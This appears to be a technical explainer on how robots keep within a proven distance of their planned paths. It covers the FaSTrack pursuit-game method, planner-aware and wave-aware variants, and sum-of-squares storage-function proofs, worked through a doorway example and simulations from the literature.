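# Tracking-error bounds between high-level planners and low-level controllers

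## Why a safe plan needs a bound on tracking error

A tracking-error bound is a limit on how far a robot can stray from its planned motion. Many drones, cars and walking robots use two programs to move. A planner chooses a path around the obstacles, using a simplified description of the robot, and a faster program, the tracking controller, uses the gap between the robot and the plan to compute motor commands. No real robot follows a plan exactly, but if engineers can show that a robot always stays within 30 cm of its plan, any plan that stays at least the robot's radius plus 30 cm from every obstacle is safe to execute.

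Engineers establish bounds on tracking error by proof from known equations, by computer-checked proof about a neural network, by statistics from sampled runs, or by trials on real machines. The work required depends largely on the tracking controller. Engineers can analyze a one-line control rule by hand, but a learned controller is a trained neural network with no such formula to inspect.

### A slow planner and a fast controller

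The division of labour between planner and controller is old. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) illustrates it with the Apollo missions. Guidance worked out a trajectory to the goal, navigation estimated the craft's position and motion, and control applied the forces that kept the craft on the trajectory. Guidance passed the reference trajectory down to control, and the tracking error went back up.

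Planning and control are split because they have to run at different speeds. A planner has to look well ahead and weigh many routes, which takes time, while an unstable aircraft or a walking robot needs constant correction. According to Matni and colleagues, the feedback loops at a robot's motors run at 1,000 cycles a second or more. A controller running that fast has time only for simple rules, such as a command proportional to the error, or for a small optimisation problem. *SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner for drones that fly among moving obstacles. It reports 18 to 36 milliseconds for a full replan on the drone's own computer, or roughly 28 to 56 plans a second, which is fast for a planner but much too slow for controlling a motor.

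The planner reaches even its modest speed only by using a simplified model of the system. In *FaSTrack*, which introduces a method that derives the bound from a pursuit game, Herbert, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin point out that safe trajectories can be rigorously computed in real time only for systems of about two dimensions. Realistic models of cars, planes and quadrotors have more.

*Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (Stamouli, Tsiamis et al., 2025) shows in a small simulation that the lower layer's update rate can determine whether a safe plan exists. A robot must cross a maze whose narrowest corridors are 0.75 units wide. The planner runs once a second, and its model lets the robot's acceleration change instantly. In the more detailed model, the motors control only the rate at which acceleration changes, and that rate is limited. If the tracking controller also runs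 once a second, the best guarantee is that the robot stays within 0.83 units of the plan. This is more than the corridor's width, so no plan is permissible. At two updates a second, the guaranteed distance drops to 0.23 units, which leaves the planner a strip 0.29 units wide down the middle of the narrowest corridor. Faster updates tighten the guarantee further, but with this design method they also reduce the acceleration the planner may use.

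### How a collision-free plan ends in a collision

A machine may be unable to follow its plan. Herbert and colleagues give the example of a cyclist following a pedestrian's path, which runs straight at a tree and turns through 90 degrees at the last moment. A bicycle cannot turn that sharply, so the cyclist hits the tree even though the path never touches it. Stamouli and colleagues show the same effect in their maze. In one run, the planned path stays in the safe area throughout, but the robot following it does not. The robot strays from the path where the plan changes direction, because it needs time to build up the new acceleration.

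Wind can do the same to a plan that would be feasible in still air. *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021), the full paper on the pursuit-game method, deliberately leaves disturbances out of the planner's model to keep planning fast, so something else has to account for them.

Less obviously, the plan itself can be unsafe, because many planners represent a path as a series of points and check for collisions only at those points. A robot that moves at 0.5 m/s and has one checked point per second travels half a metre between checks, and could hit a narrow post in that gap. Kondo and colleagues compare eighteen earlier drone planners. Nine offer no guarantee of collision avoidance, and six enforce it only at separate instants. Only three guarantee it along the whole path, and two of those assume that nothing in the surroundings moves.

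Their own planner avoids this problem by using Bézier curves, which are smooth curves defined by a few control points. A Bézier curve never leaves the smallest convex region containing its control points. If all four control points of a piece lie inside a convex, obstacle-free region, the whole piece does too, so the planner doesn't have to check the points in between.

This protects only the plan, however, because the proof assumes that the drone follows it perfectly. A tracking-error bound keeps the robot close to the planned state but does not ensure that the plan is safe. If the planned state passes through a post between two waypoints, the robot may well do so too. The guarantee of Stamouli and colleagues has this weakness. The distance between robot and plan stays within the bound at every step of the fast controller, but the robot is proven to avoid the walls only at the planner's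 steps, once a second. Matni and colleagues note the same problem in layered designs generally, and address it by adding a constraint to the fast layer that limits how quickly the machine may approach the edge of the safe region.

### The terms

The *planning model* is the simplified description of the machine that the planner uses. Its state z is often just a position, or a position and a velocity, and the planner's input v is restricted to a permitted set. The *tracking model* is a more detailed description of the same machine as it follows the plan. Its state x changes according to the motor command u and a disturbance d, such as wind. The *disturbance set* is the range of values of d for which the bound holds.

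The *tracking error* e is the difference between the machine's state x and the planned state z at the same instant. A robot that is on the planned path but two seconds late therefore has a tracking error, which matters when obstacles move. If the planning and tracking models describe the machine by the same quantities, e = x − z. Usually the tracking model has more quantities, so *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking* (Li, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) uses a function π to add the missing ones to the planned state, and defines e = φ(x, z)(x − π(z)). The factor φ can express the error in other coordinates, for example along axes that turn with the planned heading.

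A *tracking-error bound* is a set of errors. Li and colleagues call a set O a bound for starting errors in a set I if e(t) remains in O at all later times, for every starting error in I, every permitted planner input and every disturbance in the disturbance set. Statistical versions require only that e(t) remain in O with a stated probability. Because the definition covers every permitted planner input, engineers can compute the bound before anyone has seen the obstacles or chosen a route, but the bound must also cover plans that no sensible planner would make.

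An *invariant set* is a set that the error cannot leave once it is inside, under the stated assumptions. Such a set therefore bounds the tracking error of any robot whose error starts inside it. Chen and colleagues meet this starting condition by choosing the first planned state so that the robot's error is already within the bound.

As the bound moves with the planned state, it sweeps out a *tube* around the planned path. The tube may widen or narrow along the path. A plan is safe when its whole tube, enlarged to account for the robot's body, touches no obstacle.

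### Enlarged obstacles and smaller goals

A planner that handles single points cannot easily check a tube against obstacles, so it enlarges every obstacle by the bound and treats the robot as a point that must stay outside the enlarged obstacles. This enlargement is a Minkowski sum, which adds every vector in one set to every vector in another. For a circular bound of radius r, it pushes the surface of each obstacle outwards by r. Chen and colleagues usually expand each obstacle by the bound's greatest extent along each axis, which is cruder but faster to compute.

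The planner has to shrink the goal region for the same reason. If the robot must end up inside a circle of radius 0.5 m and may be up to 0.3 m from its plan, the plan has to end within 0.2 m of the centre. If the circle's radius is smaller than the bound, no plan can guarantee that the robot ends up inside it.

Li and colleagues write both steps as one condition. A planned state z is admissible only if every machine state compatible with z and the bound satisfies the machine's constraints. These constraints can apply to quantities other than position, so a bound that includes velocity error also lowers the top speed the planner may use.

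In the maze example, Stamouli and colleagues shrink the planner's region by the bound. The starting point of the earlier unsafe run now falls outside that region, so the planner may no longer start there. From another starting point, the robot strays out of the shrunken region when the plan changes direction, but it stays inside the real walls, as the margin is meant to ensure.

Roboticists enlarged obstacles long before they could compute tracking-error bounds, according to Herbert and colleagues, who add that padding by guesswork makes crashes much rarer but doesn't rule them out. Chen and colleagues call this guessed padding an "ad hoc safety margin". The planner enlarges obstacles in the same way whether the margin is guessed or computed.

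Another option is to base the safety margin on measured errors, which is better than guessing. In flights on their real drone, Kondo and colleagues add a 0.3 m buffer around moving obstacles, large enough to cover the errors they had observed on that drone. But this single buffer has to cover the drone's tracking error, errors in each obstacle's estimated position, and any underestimate of the obstacle's size. There is also no guarantee that later flights will resemble the ones used to set the buffer.

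### A doorway worked by hand

Consider a round robot of radius 0.15 m on a flat floor. The planner moves a point p at a velocity v of at most 0.5 m/s in any direction. The robot's position x obeys

x′ = u + d,

where the prime means rate of change, the commanded velocity u is at most 1 m/s and the wind d is at most 0.1 m/s. The tracking error is e = x − p, and the tracking controller is u = −2e: the robot heads for the planned point at a speed, in metres per second, of twice its distance in metres.

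Subtracting the motion of the plan from the motion of the robot gives

e′ = −2e + (d − v).

The bracketed term is the velocity that drives the robot and the plan apart. At worst, the plan moves away from the robot at 0.5 m/s while the wind blows the robot back at 0.1 m/s, so this velocity never exceeds 0.6 m/s. When the robot is 0.3 m from the plan, the controller pulls it back at 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m/s, which cancels even the worst case. A robot that starts within 0.3 m of the plan therefore stays within 0.3 m of it. The disc of radius 0.3 m is thus an invariant set, and 0.3 m is the tracking-error bound for these starting positions. The command at the edge of the disc is 0.6 m/s, within the limit of 1 m/s, so the motors can deliver it.

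A smaller disc would not always contain the error. If the robot starts exactly on the plan and the plan then runs at full speed into a headwind, the error after t seconds is 0.3 × (1 − exp(−2t)) metres. It reaches 0.26 m after one second and then approaches 0.3 m.

Suppose the robot has to pass through a doorway 1 m wide. A path down the middle is 0.5 m from each post. The robot's radius and the tracking-error bound take up 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.45 m of that, which leaves 0.05 m to spare on each side. When the planner enlarges the posts by 0.45 m, the gap between them is 0.1 m wide.

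A margin chosen by guesswork could be too small or too large here. A margin of 0.2 m is too small even without wind, because the robot trails its plan by 0.25 m at full speed. With 0.4 m, the planner can no longer find a path through the doorway, since 0.15 + 0.4 is more than 0.5.

The bound is still conservative. If the plan runs straight through the doorway, the lag lies along the path, so once any earlier sideways error has died away, only the wind pushes the robot towards a post, by at most 0.05 m. The other 0.25 m covers plans that move sideways at full speed. A designer could remove much of it by also passing the planned velocity to the controller, with u = v − 2e. If the real robot matched x′ = u + d exactly, this would cancel the plan's motion and leave a bound of 0.05 m, but any mismatch makes the cancellation less accurate.

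Raising the gain, the number 2 in the controller, would also shrink the bound, but inertia and delay limit how high the gain can go in practice. With u = −ke the bound is 0.6/k metres, so a gain of 12 would give 0.05 m in the model. The model lets the velocity change the instant the command does, whereas a real robot has mass to accelerate and acts on slightly old measurements. With a delay of 0.15 seconds between measurement and motion, this controller becomes unstable once the gain exceeds π/(2 × 0.15), or about 10.5. At a gain of 12 the robot would swing back and forth across its plan, wider each time, until the speed limit stopped the growth. A designer therefore has to accept a moderate gain and the larger bound that comes with it.

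### What to ask of a bound

Like any tracking-error bound, the 0.3 m in the doorway example depends on its assumptions. The plan must move no faster than 0.5 m/s, the wind must be no stronger than 0.1 m/s, and the robot must start within 0.3 m of the plan and respond at once. A bound also needs a proof. For u = −2e, the proof is a few lines of algebra that anyone can check, but a neural network makes the algebra far harder. Matni and colleagues observe that widely used tracking controllers typically come with no error guarantee. Finally, a
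 planner's user needs to know what still holds if an assumption fails. Kondo and colleagues report that if the combined errors outgrow the buffer, their drone may leave its safe corridor and hit something.

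## Proof by pursuit game: FaSTrack

In the doorway example, the control rule came first and the bound followed from it. FaSTrack (Fast and Safe Tracking) finds both together. It treats tracking as a chase in which the machine pursues the planned state, which moves away as fast as the planning model permits, while the wind pushes in the worst direction. Before the machine sets out, a computer calculates how far it can fall from the planned state if it pursues as well as it can. That distance gives the tracking-error bound, and the best way to pursue gives the tracking controller.

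The idea comes from research on shared airspace. *Safe Sequential Path Planning Under Disturbances and Imperfect Information* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives drones a strict order of priority. Each drone plans around the drones that rank above it, treating them as moving obstacles. This works if every drone flies exactly the trajectory it has announced, which no drone can do in wind. One of the paper's remedies is for each drone to also announce a guaranteed limit on how far it will stray from its trajectory. The drone plans with only part of its speed and turning range and keeps the rest for correcting errors. In a simulation, Bansal and colleagues cut the maximum planned turn rate from 1 to 0.6 and fixed the planned speed at 0.75, within the drones' range of 0.5 to 1. A drone could then follow any such plan to within 0.075 units of distance. Because of this reserve, the highest-ranking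 drone had to leave 1.61 time units before its scheduled arrival, compared with 1.35 when a central controller directed every drone.

In this early version, Bansal and colleagues had to guess an error radius. A computer then searched for starting errors from which the drone could stay within that radius forever. If it found any, those errors formed an invariant set and the radius was valid; otherwise, the engineers had to guess again. FaSTrack avoids the guessing by computing the largest future error for every starting error at once. It also lets the planner use a model with fewer state variables than the tracking model, whereas the 2016 planner used all of the drone's state variables with weaker controls.

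### The machine as seen from the plan

The first step is to write down the relative system, the equations of motion of the machine as seen from the moving planned state. Chen and colleagues define the relative state as

r = Φ(x, z)(x − Qz).

The relative state has the same form as the general definition of the tracking error, except that the matrix Q fills in zeros for the quantities that the planning model leaves out. It therefore contains both the tracking error e and the machine's remaining quantities, such as its speed, which have no planned counterpart but affect how the error develops.

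Their running example is a car. The tracking model has five quantities: two for position, the heading, the speed s and the turn rate ω. The commands are a forward acceleration and an angular acceleration. The planning model is a car that always moves at a speed of 0.1 and whose turn rate w the planner can set directly, up to 1.5 either way. (The example has no units.) In axes that move and turn with the planned car, the errors in position and heading obey

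a′ = s cos θ − 0.1 + wb + d₁

b′ = s sin θ − wa + d₂

θ′ = ω − w,

where a is how far the real car is ahead of the planned one, b is how far it is to the side, θ is the difference in heading, and d₁ and d₂ are disturbances of at most 0.02. The terms with w appear because the axes turn with the plan.

The car's absolute position and heading do not appear in these equations, so a single computation covers every position and heading. Without a suitable Φ, the absolute position or heading would remain in the equations and make the problem larger. For mobile robots, Φ is usually either no change or a rotation, but Chen and colleagues warn that it may be difficult to find for other systems.

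### The value function

Next, the designer chooses an error function l(r), which measures how bad each relative state is. For the car it is the squared distance a² + b², so a difference in heading does not by itself add to the error. The designer could include heading or velocity if the planner has limits on them.

The value function V(r, T) is the largest l that occurs within the next T seconds, starting from r, when both sides play their best. In symbols,

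V(r, T) = sup over v and d, inf over u, of the maximum of l(r(t)) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T.

The tracking controller picks the motor command u to keep this maximum small. The opposing side picks the planner input v and the disturbance d to make it large, and may react to the current motor command but not to future ones. Real planners do not choose their inputs to increase the tracking error, but Chen and colleagues assume they do, so that the bound holds whatever the planner does.

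The game is easy to solve for the doorway robot. Its top speed is 1 m/s, and the plan and the wind together can widen the gap at no more than 0.6 m/s. If the robot always heads for the planned point at top speed, the gap shrinks at 0.4 m/s or more. The largest future distance is then the present distance, so with l equal to distance, V is |e|. The lowest value of V is zero, at e = 0, so the game gives a bound of zero.

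The control rule u = −2e needed 0.3 m for the same robot. The difference comes from an unrealistic tracking model, in which the robot can instantly reverse direction at full speed. A robot using the optimal rule would switch direction endlessly around the planned point. In a tracking model with inertia, the robot needs time to reverse, so a sudden turn in the plan opens a gap between the robot and the planned point, and the lowest value is above zero. The game can account only for delays that the tracking model includes.

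### Reading the bound and the controller off a grid

For most machines nobody can write V down as a formula, so a computer stores its values on a grid of relative states. The values satisfy a Hamilton–Jacobi variational inequality, which describes how V changes as the game gets longer. Let g(r, u, v, d) be the rate of change of r, and let ∇V be the gradient of V, which points in the direction in which V rises fastest. Then ∇V · g is the rate at which V changes as the machine moves. With both sides playing their best, this rate is

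H(r) = min over u, max over v and d, of ∇V · g(r, u, v, d),

and the inequality is

max { H(r) − ∂V/∂T, l(r) − V } = 0, with V(r, 0) = l(r).

The computer starts with a game of zero length, where V equals l. To make the game slightly longer, it adds H times the extra time to V at every grid point, then raises any value that has fallen below l back to l. It repeats this until the values stop changing. For the doorway robot, H is −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, so each step lowers V below l and then raises it back, leaving V equal to l.

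The bound is the set of relative states where the settled value function V∞ takes its lowest value. Chen and colleagues add a small tolerance because V∞ is computed numerically. A planner needs a bound on the error e alone, so they keep every e that appears in this set for at least one value of the other quantities. For the car, the lowest value is about 0.004 and the bound is about 0.065. A machine can be within the position bound and still be outside the full set. For example, a quadrotor exactly at its planned position but moving much too fast will soon be far away, so V is high in that state.

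At each instant, the tracking controller uses the gradient of V to find the command u that achieves the minimum in H. For the car, forward acceleration affects V only through the speed, so the car brakes as hard as it can if V rises with speed and accelerates as hard as it can if V falls with speed. The computer stores the gradient as a table, so the car only has to look up the entry for its current relative state.

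### Why the error cannot leave

The main proposition is that V∞ never increases along the chase. If the relative state is r now and r(t) after t seconds of best play, then

V∞(r(t)) ≤ V∞(r).

The proof follows from the definition of V∞(r) as the largest value of l over the entire future from r. The future from r(t) is the same future without its first t seconds, and removing them cannot increase the maximum. Because the equations do not change with time, the remaining future is also a new game starting from r(t), so its maximum is V∞(r(t)). Therefore, V∞(r(t)) ≤ V∞(r).

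For any level c, the set where V∞ ≤ c is therefore invariant, meaning a machine that starts there stays there. Since l is never larger than V∞, the error function also stays at or below c. The designer can use the lowest level, which gives the tightest bound, or a higher one.

The proof follows a path under the worst-case plan and wind. Chen and colleagues argue that any other plan or wind only makes tracking easier. Siriya, Chen and Pu (2024), in *Towards Fast and Safety-Guaranteed Trajectory Planning and Tracking for Time-Varying Systems*, are more cautious about the same step and write only that the result should still hold. Wherever V∞ has a gradient, a short argument shows that V∞ cannot rise. Once the values have converged, H is zero or negative, and the controller's command keeps ∇V∞ · g at or below H for every permitted plan and wind. A value function can also have ridges and creases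 where there is no gradient, which this argument does not cover.

Siriya and colleagues point out that the guarantee also assumes the exact value function V, which a grid only approximates. The approximation approaches V as the grid spacing shrinks, but they leave the effect of the remaining error to future work. The pursuit-game proof therefore applies to the exact V, and the guarantee holds for a machine that uses a table of V only up to an error that neither paper bounds.

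### When the plan can outrun the machine

Sometimes V(e, T) does not converge. Suppose the doorway robot has a weaker motor, with a top speed of 0.5 m/s. The plan and the wind can widen the gap at 0.6 m/s, but the robot can close it at only 0.5 m/s, so the error can grow by 0.1 m every second. H is 0.1, and V(e, T) = |e| + 0.1T rises without limit as T grows, so no constant bound exists.

The designer can slow the planning model down until the values settle, which Chen and colleagues say often works. They also note that nobody knows in general which pairs of models will settle. Otherwise the designer can fix a time horizon T and let the bound grow. The bound τ seconds after the start is

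B(τ) = { r : V(r, T − τ) ≤ V_min },

where V_min is the lowest value of V(r, T). As τ increases, less of the game remains, so V is smaller at each r and more relative states fit in the set. The proof is the same as before, with the remaining time written in. For the slow robot and a horizon of 10 seconds, V_min is 1 m, and the formula reduces to |e| ≤ 0.1τ. The bound is zero at the start, 0.5 m after five seconds and 1 m at the end. A planner with a constant bound would have to keep 1 m away from everything for the whole ten seconds.

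The bound can shrink during a run, since plans and winds are rarely at their worst. At each step the computer finds the smallest τ for which the present relative state lies in B(τ). If the slow robot is only 0.2 m from its plan after five seconds, that τ is 2 seconds. The planner can then restart from the bound at τ = 2 seconds and let it grow from there, so the guarantee lasts another 8 seconds instead of 5.

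### The loop on the machine

While the machine moves, its computer repeats a cycle. It adds any newly sensed obstacles to the map and enlarges them by the bound. The planner then supplies the next planned state, and the computer calculates the machine's state relative to it. A controller turns this relative state into a motor command, which the machine applies until the next cycle. If the bound grows over time, the planner enlarges the obstacles more for later parts of the plan than for earlier ones.

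The sensors must detect an obstacle before the bound around the planned state reaches it. If the planned state can stop instantly, Chen and colleagues require a sensing range of at least the bound plus the farthest the planned state can move in one cycle. In a 2017 version of the paper, they required twice the bound plus that distance. The stricter rule makes sense for a sensor mounted on the machine, because the machine may be one bound away from the planned state, on the side away from the obstacle. A planner that cannot stop instantly needs another method to ensure it always has a safe way to continue.

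The optimal controller doesn't have to act all the time. While V is below the designer's chosen level c, the machine can use any controller, provided that the optimal one takes over as soon as V reaches c. V changes continuously, so it must reach c before it can exceed it, and from then on the optimal controller stops it from rising. Chen and colleagues suggest using a fuel-saving controller inside the bound. A learned controller is also allowed, because the proof does not depend on how it was trained or what it does inside the bound. Engineers can therefore guarantee the bound without analysing the neural network, as long as they know the machine's equations and can solve the game.

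Giving a learned controller more freedom requires wider margins around obstacles. At the lowest level of the doorway robot's value function, the permitted set is a single point, so the controller would have no room to act. At the 0.3 m level, it can act freely within a disc of that radius, but the planner has to enlarge every obstacle by 0.3 m.

Timing also matters because the proof assumes an immediate switch, whereas a real computer checks only at intervals. Suppose it checks ten times a second, and the learned controller drives the doorway robot straight away from the plan at top speed. If the plan and the wind are also at their worst, the gap grows at 1.6 m/s, or 0.16 m between checks. To keep the gap within 0.3 m, the optimal controller has to take over at 0.14 m. Chen and colleagues refer to other work for this problem and do not include it in their proof.

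The proof also requires the switch to test V, which depends on speed and tilt as well as position. In two of their simulations, Chen and colleagues instead switch when the tracking error exceeds about a quarter of the bound, which leaves a wide margin for the simple controllers they use. But a learned controller could build up a dangerous speed while its position error was still small, and a test of position error alone would then trigger the switch too late.

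### A simulated car and two quadrotors

Chen and colleagues test the method on three simulated machines, each of which obeys the same equations used to compute its bound. The simulations can show that the calculation works and how much room the bound leaves, but not whether a real car or quadrotor would obey those equations. Chen and colleagues list perfect sensing and a perfectly accurate tracking model among their assumptions, but they note that earlier projects had demonstrated the method on real hardware.

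The car has to reach a goal past three obstacles that it discovers on the way. Solving the game on a grid of roughly 55 million points took about 23 hours and 2 GB of memory. While driving, the car took about 66 milliseconds per cycle to plan and 2 milliseconds to look up a command. It used a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard feedback rule for small errors, near the plan and the optimal controller farther out. The tracking error stayed below 0.05, against a bound of 0.065. Some gap is unsurprising because the simulated disturbances were random and the planner was only directing the car to the goal.

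The model of the first quadrotor has ten quantities: position and velocity along three axes, and tilt and tilt rate about two. Its planner moves a point at up to 0.5 m/s along each axis, and the wind can add as much as 0.1 m/s. A grid for all ten quantities at the paper's resolution would have about 4 × 10¹⁷ points, and storing one number at each would take more than three million terabytes. The calculation is possible only because the model describes a quadrotor near hover, where motion along one axis does not affect motion along the others, so the game splits into two parts with four quantities each and one part with two. The four-dimensional parts took about 12 hours and 300 MB, and the two-dimensional part took 15 seconds. The values stopped changing once the game was 3.5 seconds long.

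The split works only if the error function splits as well. Chen and colleagues use the largest of the three squared errors along the axes, so the bound is a box around the planned point. In the simulation, the wind blew in the worst direction throughout, and the quadrotor stayed inside the box.

The paper gives the size of this box as about 0.9 m, which does not match its other numbers. The lowest level of the value function is 0.3, so if l is a squared distance, the error along each axis is at most √0.3, or about 0.55 m. The same conversion works for the car, where √0.004 is 0.063, close to the stated 0.065. The 2017 paper may explain the mismatch. It gives a bound of 0.81 m for the same quadrotor with a tilt command of at most 10 degrees instead of 20, and 0.81 is the square of 0.9. The 0.9 m could therefore be carried over from the earlier calculation, though neither paper states this.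 The number should be recomputed before use. Until then, 0.9 m is the safer choice, though a box that is too large wastes space and requires a better sensor. The simulated quadrotor detects obstacles from 1.5 m away, but with a bound of 0.9 m the stricter sensing rule requires more than 1.8 m.

The second quadrotor moves in a horizontal plane and has eight state variables. Its planner controls acceleration instead of velocity, and the game's values did not converge, so Chen and colleagues used a bound that grows over 15 seconds. The game again splits into four-dimensional parts. This bound needs a separate table for each time step, and computing 75 of them took about 30 hours and 17 GB. The position error stayed below 0.45 m, while the bound was never smaller than 1.11 m. The quadrotor reached its goal in 13.4 seconds, compared with 14.6 when the planner used a constant bound. The goal was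 a circle of radius 1, smaller than the bound, so in this run the method could guarantee that the quadrotor would miss the obstacles but not that it would end up inside the circle.

### The cost of each extra dimension

The number of grid points is the product of the number of points along each axis, so it grows exponentially with the number of quantities. If the car had a sixth quantity with 50 grid points, its 55 million points would become 2.7 billion. At the same speed per point, 23 hours would become 48 days, and 2 GB would become 100 GB. Chen and colleagues describe five dimensions as the method's limit. Bansal and colleagues describe the same problem with several vehicles. Even if each vehicle has only three quantities, a computer cannot solve the joint game for more than two vehicles, so they give the vehicles an order of priority, a scheme from earlier work.

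Splitting the game helps only when the equations separate into independent groups, as they do for a quadrotor near hover. A legged robot has dozens of joint angles and speeds that all affect one another, so its engineers would need a much simpler tracking model or another way to find a bound. The FaSTrack loop doesn't depend on the grid and works with any controller and a bound that holds for it. Polynomial methods can handle more dimensions for some machines, and neural networks can approximate V when a grid would be too large, but the bound then needs a separate proof.

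### Is a hostile planner too pessimistic?

The 8D quadrotor's tracking error never exceeded 0.45 m, yet its planner had to allow for at least 1.11 m. In *PA-FaSTrack*, Sahraeekhanghah (2022) attributes such gaps to the assumption of worst-case planner behavior. The wide bound can rule out passages that the quadrotor could safely use.

Her planner-aware version uses the fact that many planners build paths from standard pieces. She considers planners that produce straight segments, such as those that grow a tree of random branches until one reaches the goal. The plan does not turn along a segment, so the planner has no decisions to make in the game and the wind is the only opponent. Each segment has a small error bound that allows for the error the machine carries over from the previous segment.

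Bends in the plan need separate treatment. If a robot trails its plan by 0.25 m and the plan turns through 90 degrees, the lag that was harmless on a straight segment becomes a sideways error, and the robot may cut the corner. Sahraeekhanghah rotates the set of possible errors at the end of a segment by the angle of the bend, then finds the smallest level set of the value function that contains the rotated set. This level set becomes the bound for the next segment. The bound therefore tends to grow from bend to bend, though a slight bend may add nothing. Each time the planner replans, the calculation starts again from the robot's actual relative state.

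She compares the two methods in simulations of a five-dimensional car and a simpler four-dimensional machine whose motors control its acceleration directly. In both, the original bound is at times more than 3 m wider than hers, and with her bound the planner finds the car a path that the original would have ruled out. Unlike the original method, hers restricts the choice of planner. The path must consist of the segments assumed in the calculation, and the planner has to check each one against its own bound. If the planner later produces curves, the engineers must solve a new game.

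The game can also be too pessimistic about disturbances such as wind. Siriya and colleagues consider an underwater vehicle in regular waves, which the original method would treat as a disturbance that can push in any direction at any time. By the paper's wave equations, the water in the region they study moves at up to about 0.23 m/s, which is large compared with the plan's speed limit of 0.3 m/s along each axis. Because regular waves are predictable, they include the waves' periodic motion in the tracking model and let the opponent control only the remaining disturbance, about 0.03 m/s along each axis.

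The value function now depends on time as well as relative state, so the computer stores it for each moment over a fixed period. For waves that repeat every ten seconds, a table slightly longer than one cycle is enough for a mission of any length, because the computer can look up the matching moment. Siriya and colleagues also let the planned state jump when the planner replans, as long as the relative state stays within the chosen level set. A higher level allows longer jumps but requires a wider margin around obstacles. In one simulation, frequent replanning with such jumps brought the vehicle to its goal in 4.2 seconds instead of 7.06.

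They do not think the hostile planner is unreasonable in this setting, because a plan often runs against the waves. The vehicle then has to chase a planned state that moves away from it while the water pushes it back, much as in the game.

The wave's push also depends on the vehicle's position, and a model that includes this leaves the opponent even less to control. In an earlier comparison by Siriya and colleagues, the plan based on this model reached the goal first, the plan that used only the wave's timing came second, and the plan that treated the waves as arbitrary came last. But this model adds the vehicle's absolute position to the relative state, which raises the number of dimensions from four to six. They can solve the six-dimensional game only on a coarser grid, which makes the value function less accurate. The planner also has to do more work during the mission, because the bound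 varies with position and each obstacle needs its own enlargement.

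## Proof by energy-like functions, contraction and funnels

FaSTrack computes the worst future error from every relative state on a grid, and the grid becomes too large to compute once a model has more than about five coupled state variables. A planner needs only one set that the error cannot leave, and engineers can prove that the error stays inside a set by checking only the set's boundary.

### A condition on the edge of a set

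The proof uses a storage function S(r), a smooth function of the relative state that is low near the plan and rises away from it. Consider the set of relative states where S ≤ 1. To leave this set, the machine has to cross the edge, where S = 1, while S is rising. If the tracking controller makes S fall everywhere on the edge, the machine cannot cross, so the set is invariant. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Tracking with Model Mismatch for Fast and Safe Planning*, write the condition as

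S(r) = 1 implies S′ < 0 for every permitted planner input v,

where S′ is the rate at which S changes as the machine moves. They also require that, inside the set, the controller never asks for more than the motors can deliver.

The condition covers every permitted plan, as FaSTrack's bound does, but it doesn't account for disturbances such as wind. *Optimization Based Planner-Tracker Design for Safety Guarantees* (Yin, Bujarbaruah and colleagues, 2019) uses a version that must also hold for every value in a disturbance set.

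A storage function is much easier to find than FaSTrack's value function, because it only has to pass the test on the edge of the set, while the value function has to equal the worst future error. Many functions pass this test, and some give much larger sets than others.

As in FaSTrack, a learned controller can act inside the set, provided that the proven controller takes over when S reaches 1.

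### Turning the condition into a convex search

The edge contains infinitely many points, so a computer cannot test them one by one. If S, the controller and the equations of motion are all polynomials, checking the condition means checking whether a certain polynomial is ever negative. This is very hard in general, but a polynomial that equals a sum of squares cannot be negative.

The doorway robot shows how this works. Its error obeys e′ = −2e + w, where w = d − v is at most 0.6 m/s. Take S = |e|², so that the edge of the 0.3 m disc is |e|² = 0.09. Multiplying out the terms confirms that

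−S′ − 2(|e|² − 0.09) + 0.5(|w|² − 0.36) = 2|e − w/2|².

The right side is a sum of squares, one for each axis, so it is never negative. On the edge of the disc, the first bracket is zero. The second bracket is zero or negative because |w| is at most 0.6. Therefore −S′ cannot be negative, so S cannot rise and the robot cannot leave the disc. This proves the 0.3 m bound for every permitted plan and wind.

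For larger models, a computer searches for such an identity. It writes the polynomial as mᵀQm, where m is a list of products of the variables, and looks for a matrix Q that makes this expression a sum of squares. The multipliers, −2 and 0.5 in the doorway example, are also unknowns and may be polynomials. The search is a semidefinite program, which is a convex optimisation problem, so standard solvers can find its best solution instead of stopping at a worse one.

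The matrix Q grows much more slowly than a grid. For a polynomial of degree four in eight quantities, Q has 45 rows and columns, while a grid with 50 points along each of eight axes would have about 4 × 10¹³ points. But a close fit to a complicated set may need a high degree, and at degree six Q has 165 rows and columns.

Engineers usually want to find the controller and the storage function S together. This joint search is not convex because the rate S′ contains products of the controller's coefficients and those of S, and a semidefinite program cannot handle products of unknowns. Singh and colleagues therefore alternate between two steps. With S fixed, the computer finds the controller that makes S fall fastest at the worst point on the edge of the set, and the smallest ellipsoid that contains the set. With the controller and some of the multipliers fixed, it adjusts S to shrink the ellipsoid.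 It repeats these steps until the ellipsoid stops shrinking.

The alternation needs a starting S for which some controller works. Earlier methods obtained one from a linear approximation of the machine near zero error. This often fails for a relative system, because the linear approximation may leave some errors uncontrollable. Singh and colleagues instead start with a rough guess, allow S to rise on the edge by some amount, and then try to reduce that amount to zero. In one example with a four-state car, the search was run from ten random guesses and took seven rounds on average to reach a usable S. The search can fail, and a failure does not prove that no bound exists.

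### What the polynomial model leaves out

The equations of a car or plane contain sines and cosines, which are not polynomials. Singh and colleagues replace them with polynomials that are accurate over a limited range, and require the tracking error to stay in that range. For the car, the heading error must stay within 30 degrees either way. The best straight-line approximation to the sine over this range is off by only about 0.006 at most, but their condition has no term for this mismatch, so the proof strictly applies only to the polynomial model. An engineer could extend it to the original equations by treating the mismatch as an extra disturbance.

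Rounding leaves another gap, because the algorithm may return a storage function that violates the condition by a small numerical tolerance. A strict proof would need either a separate check that accounts for rounding or a set with some margin.

### Faster computation, looser bounds

Singh and colleagues compare their method with the pursuit game on a five-state car following a simpler car that moves at constant speed. Solving the game took about 25 hours, and the polynomial search took 5 minutes. The game's bound was tighter: 42% smaller than the polynomial bound according to the paper's text, but 42% of its size according to a caption. The polynomial bound is therefore either about 1.7 or about 2.4 times as wide.

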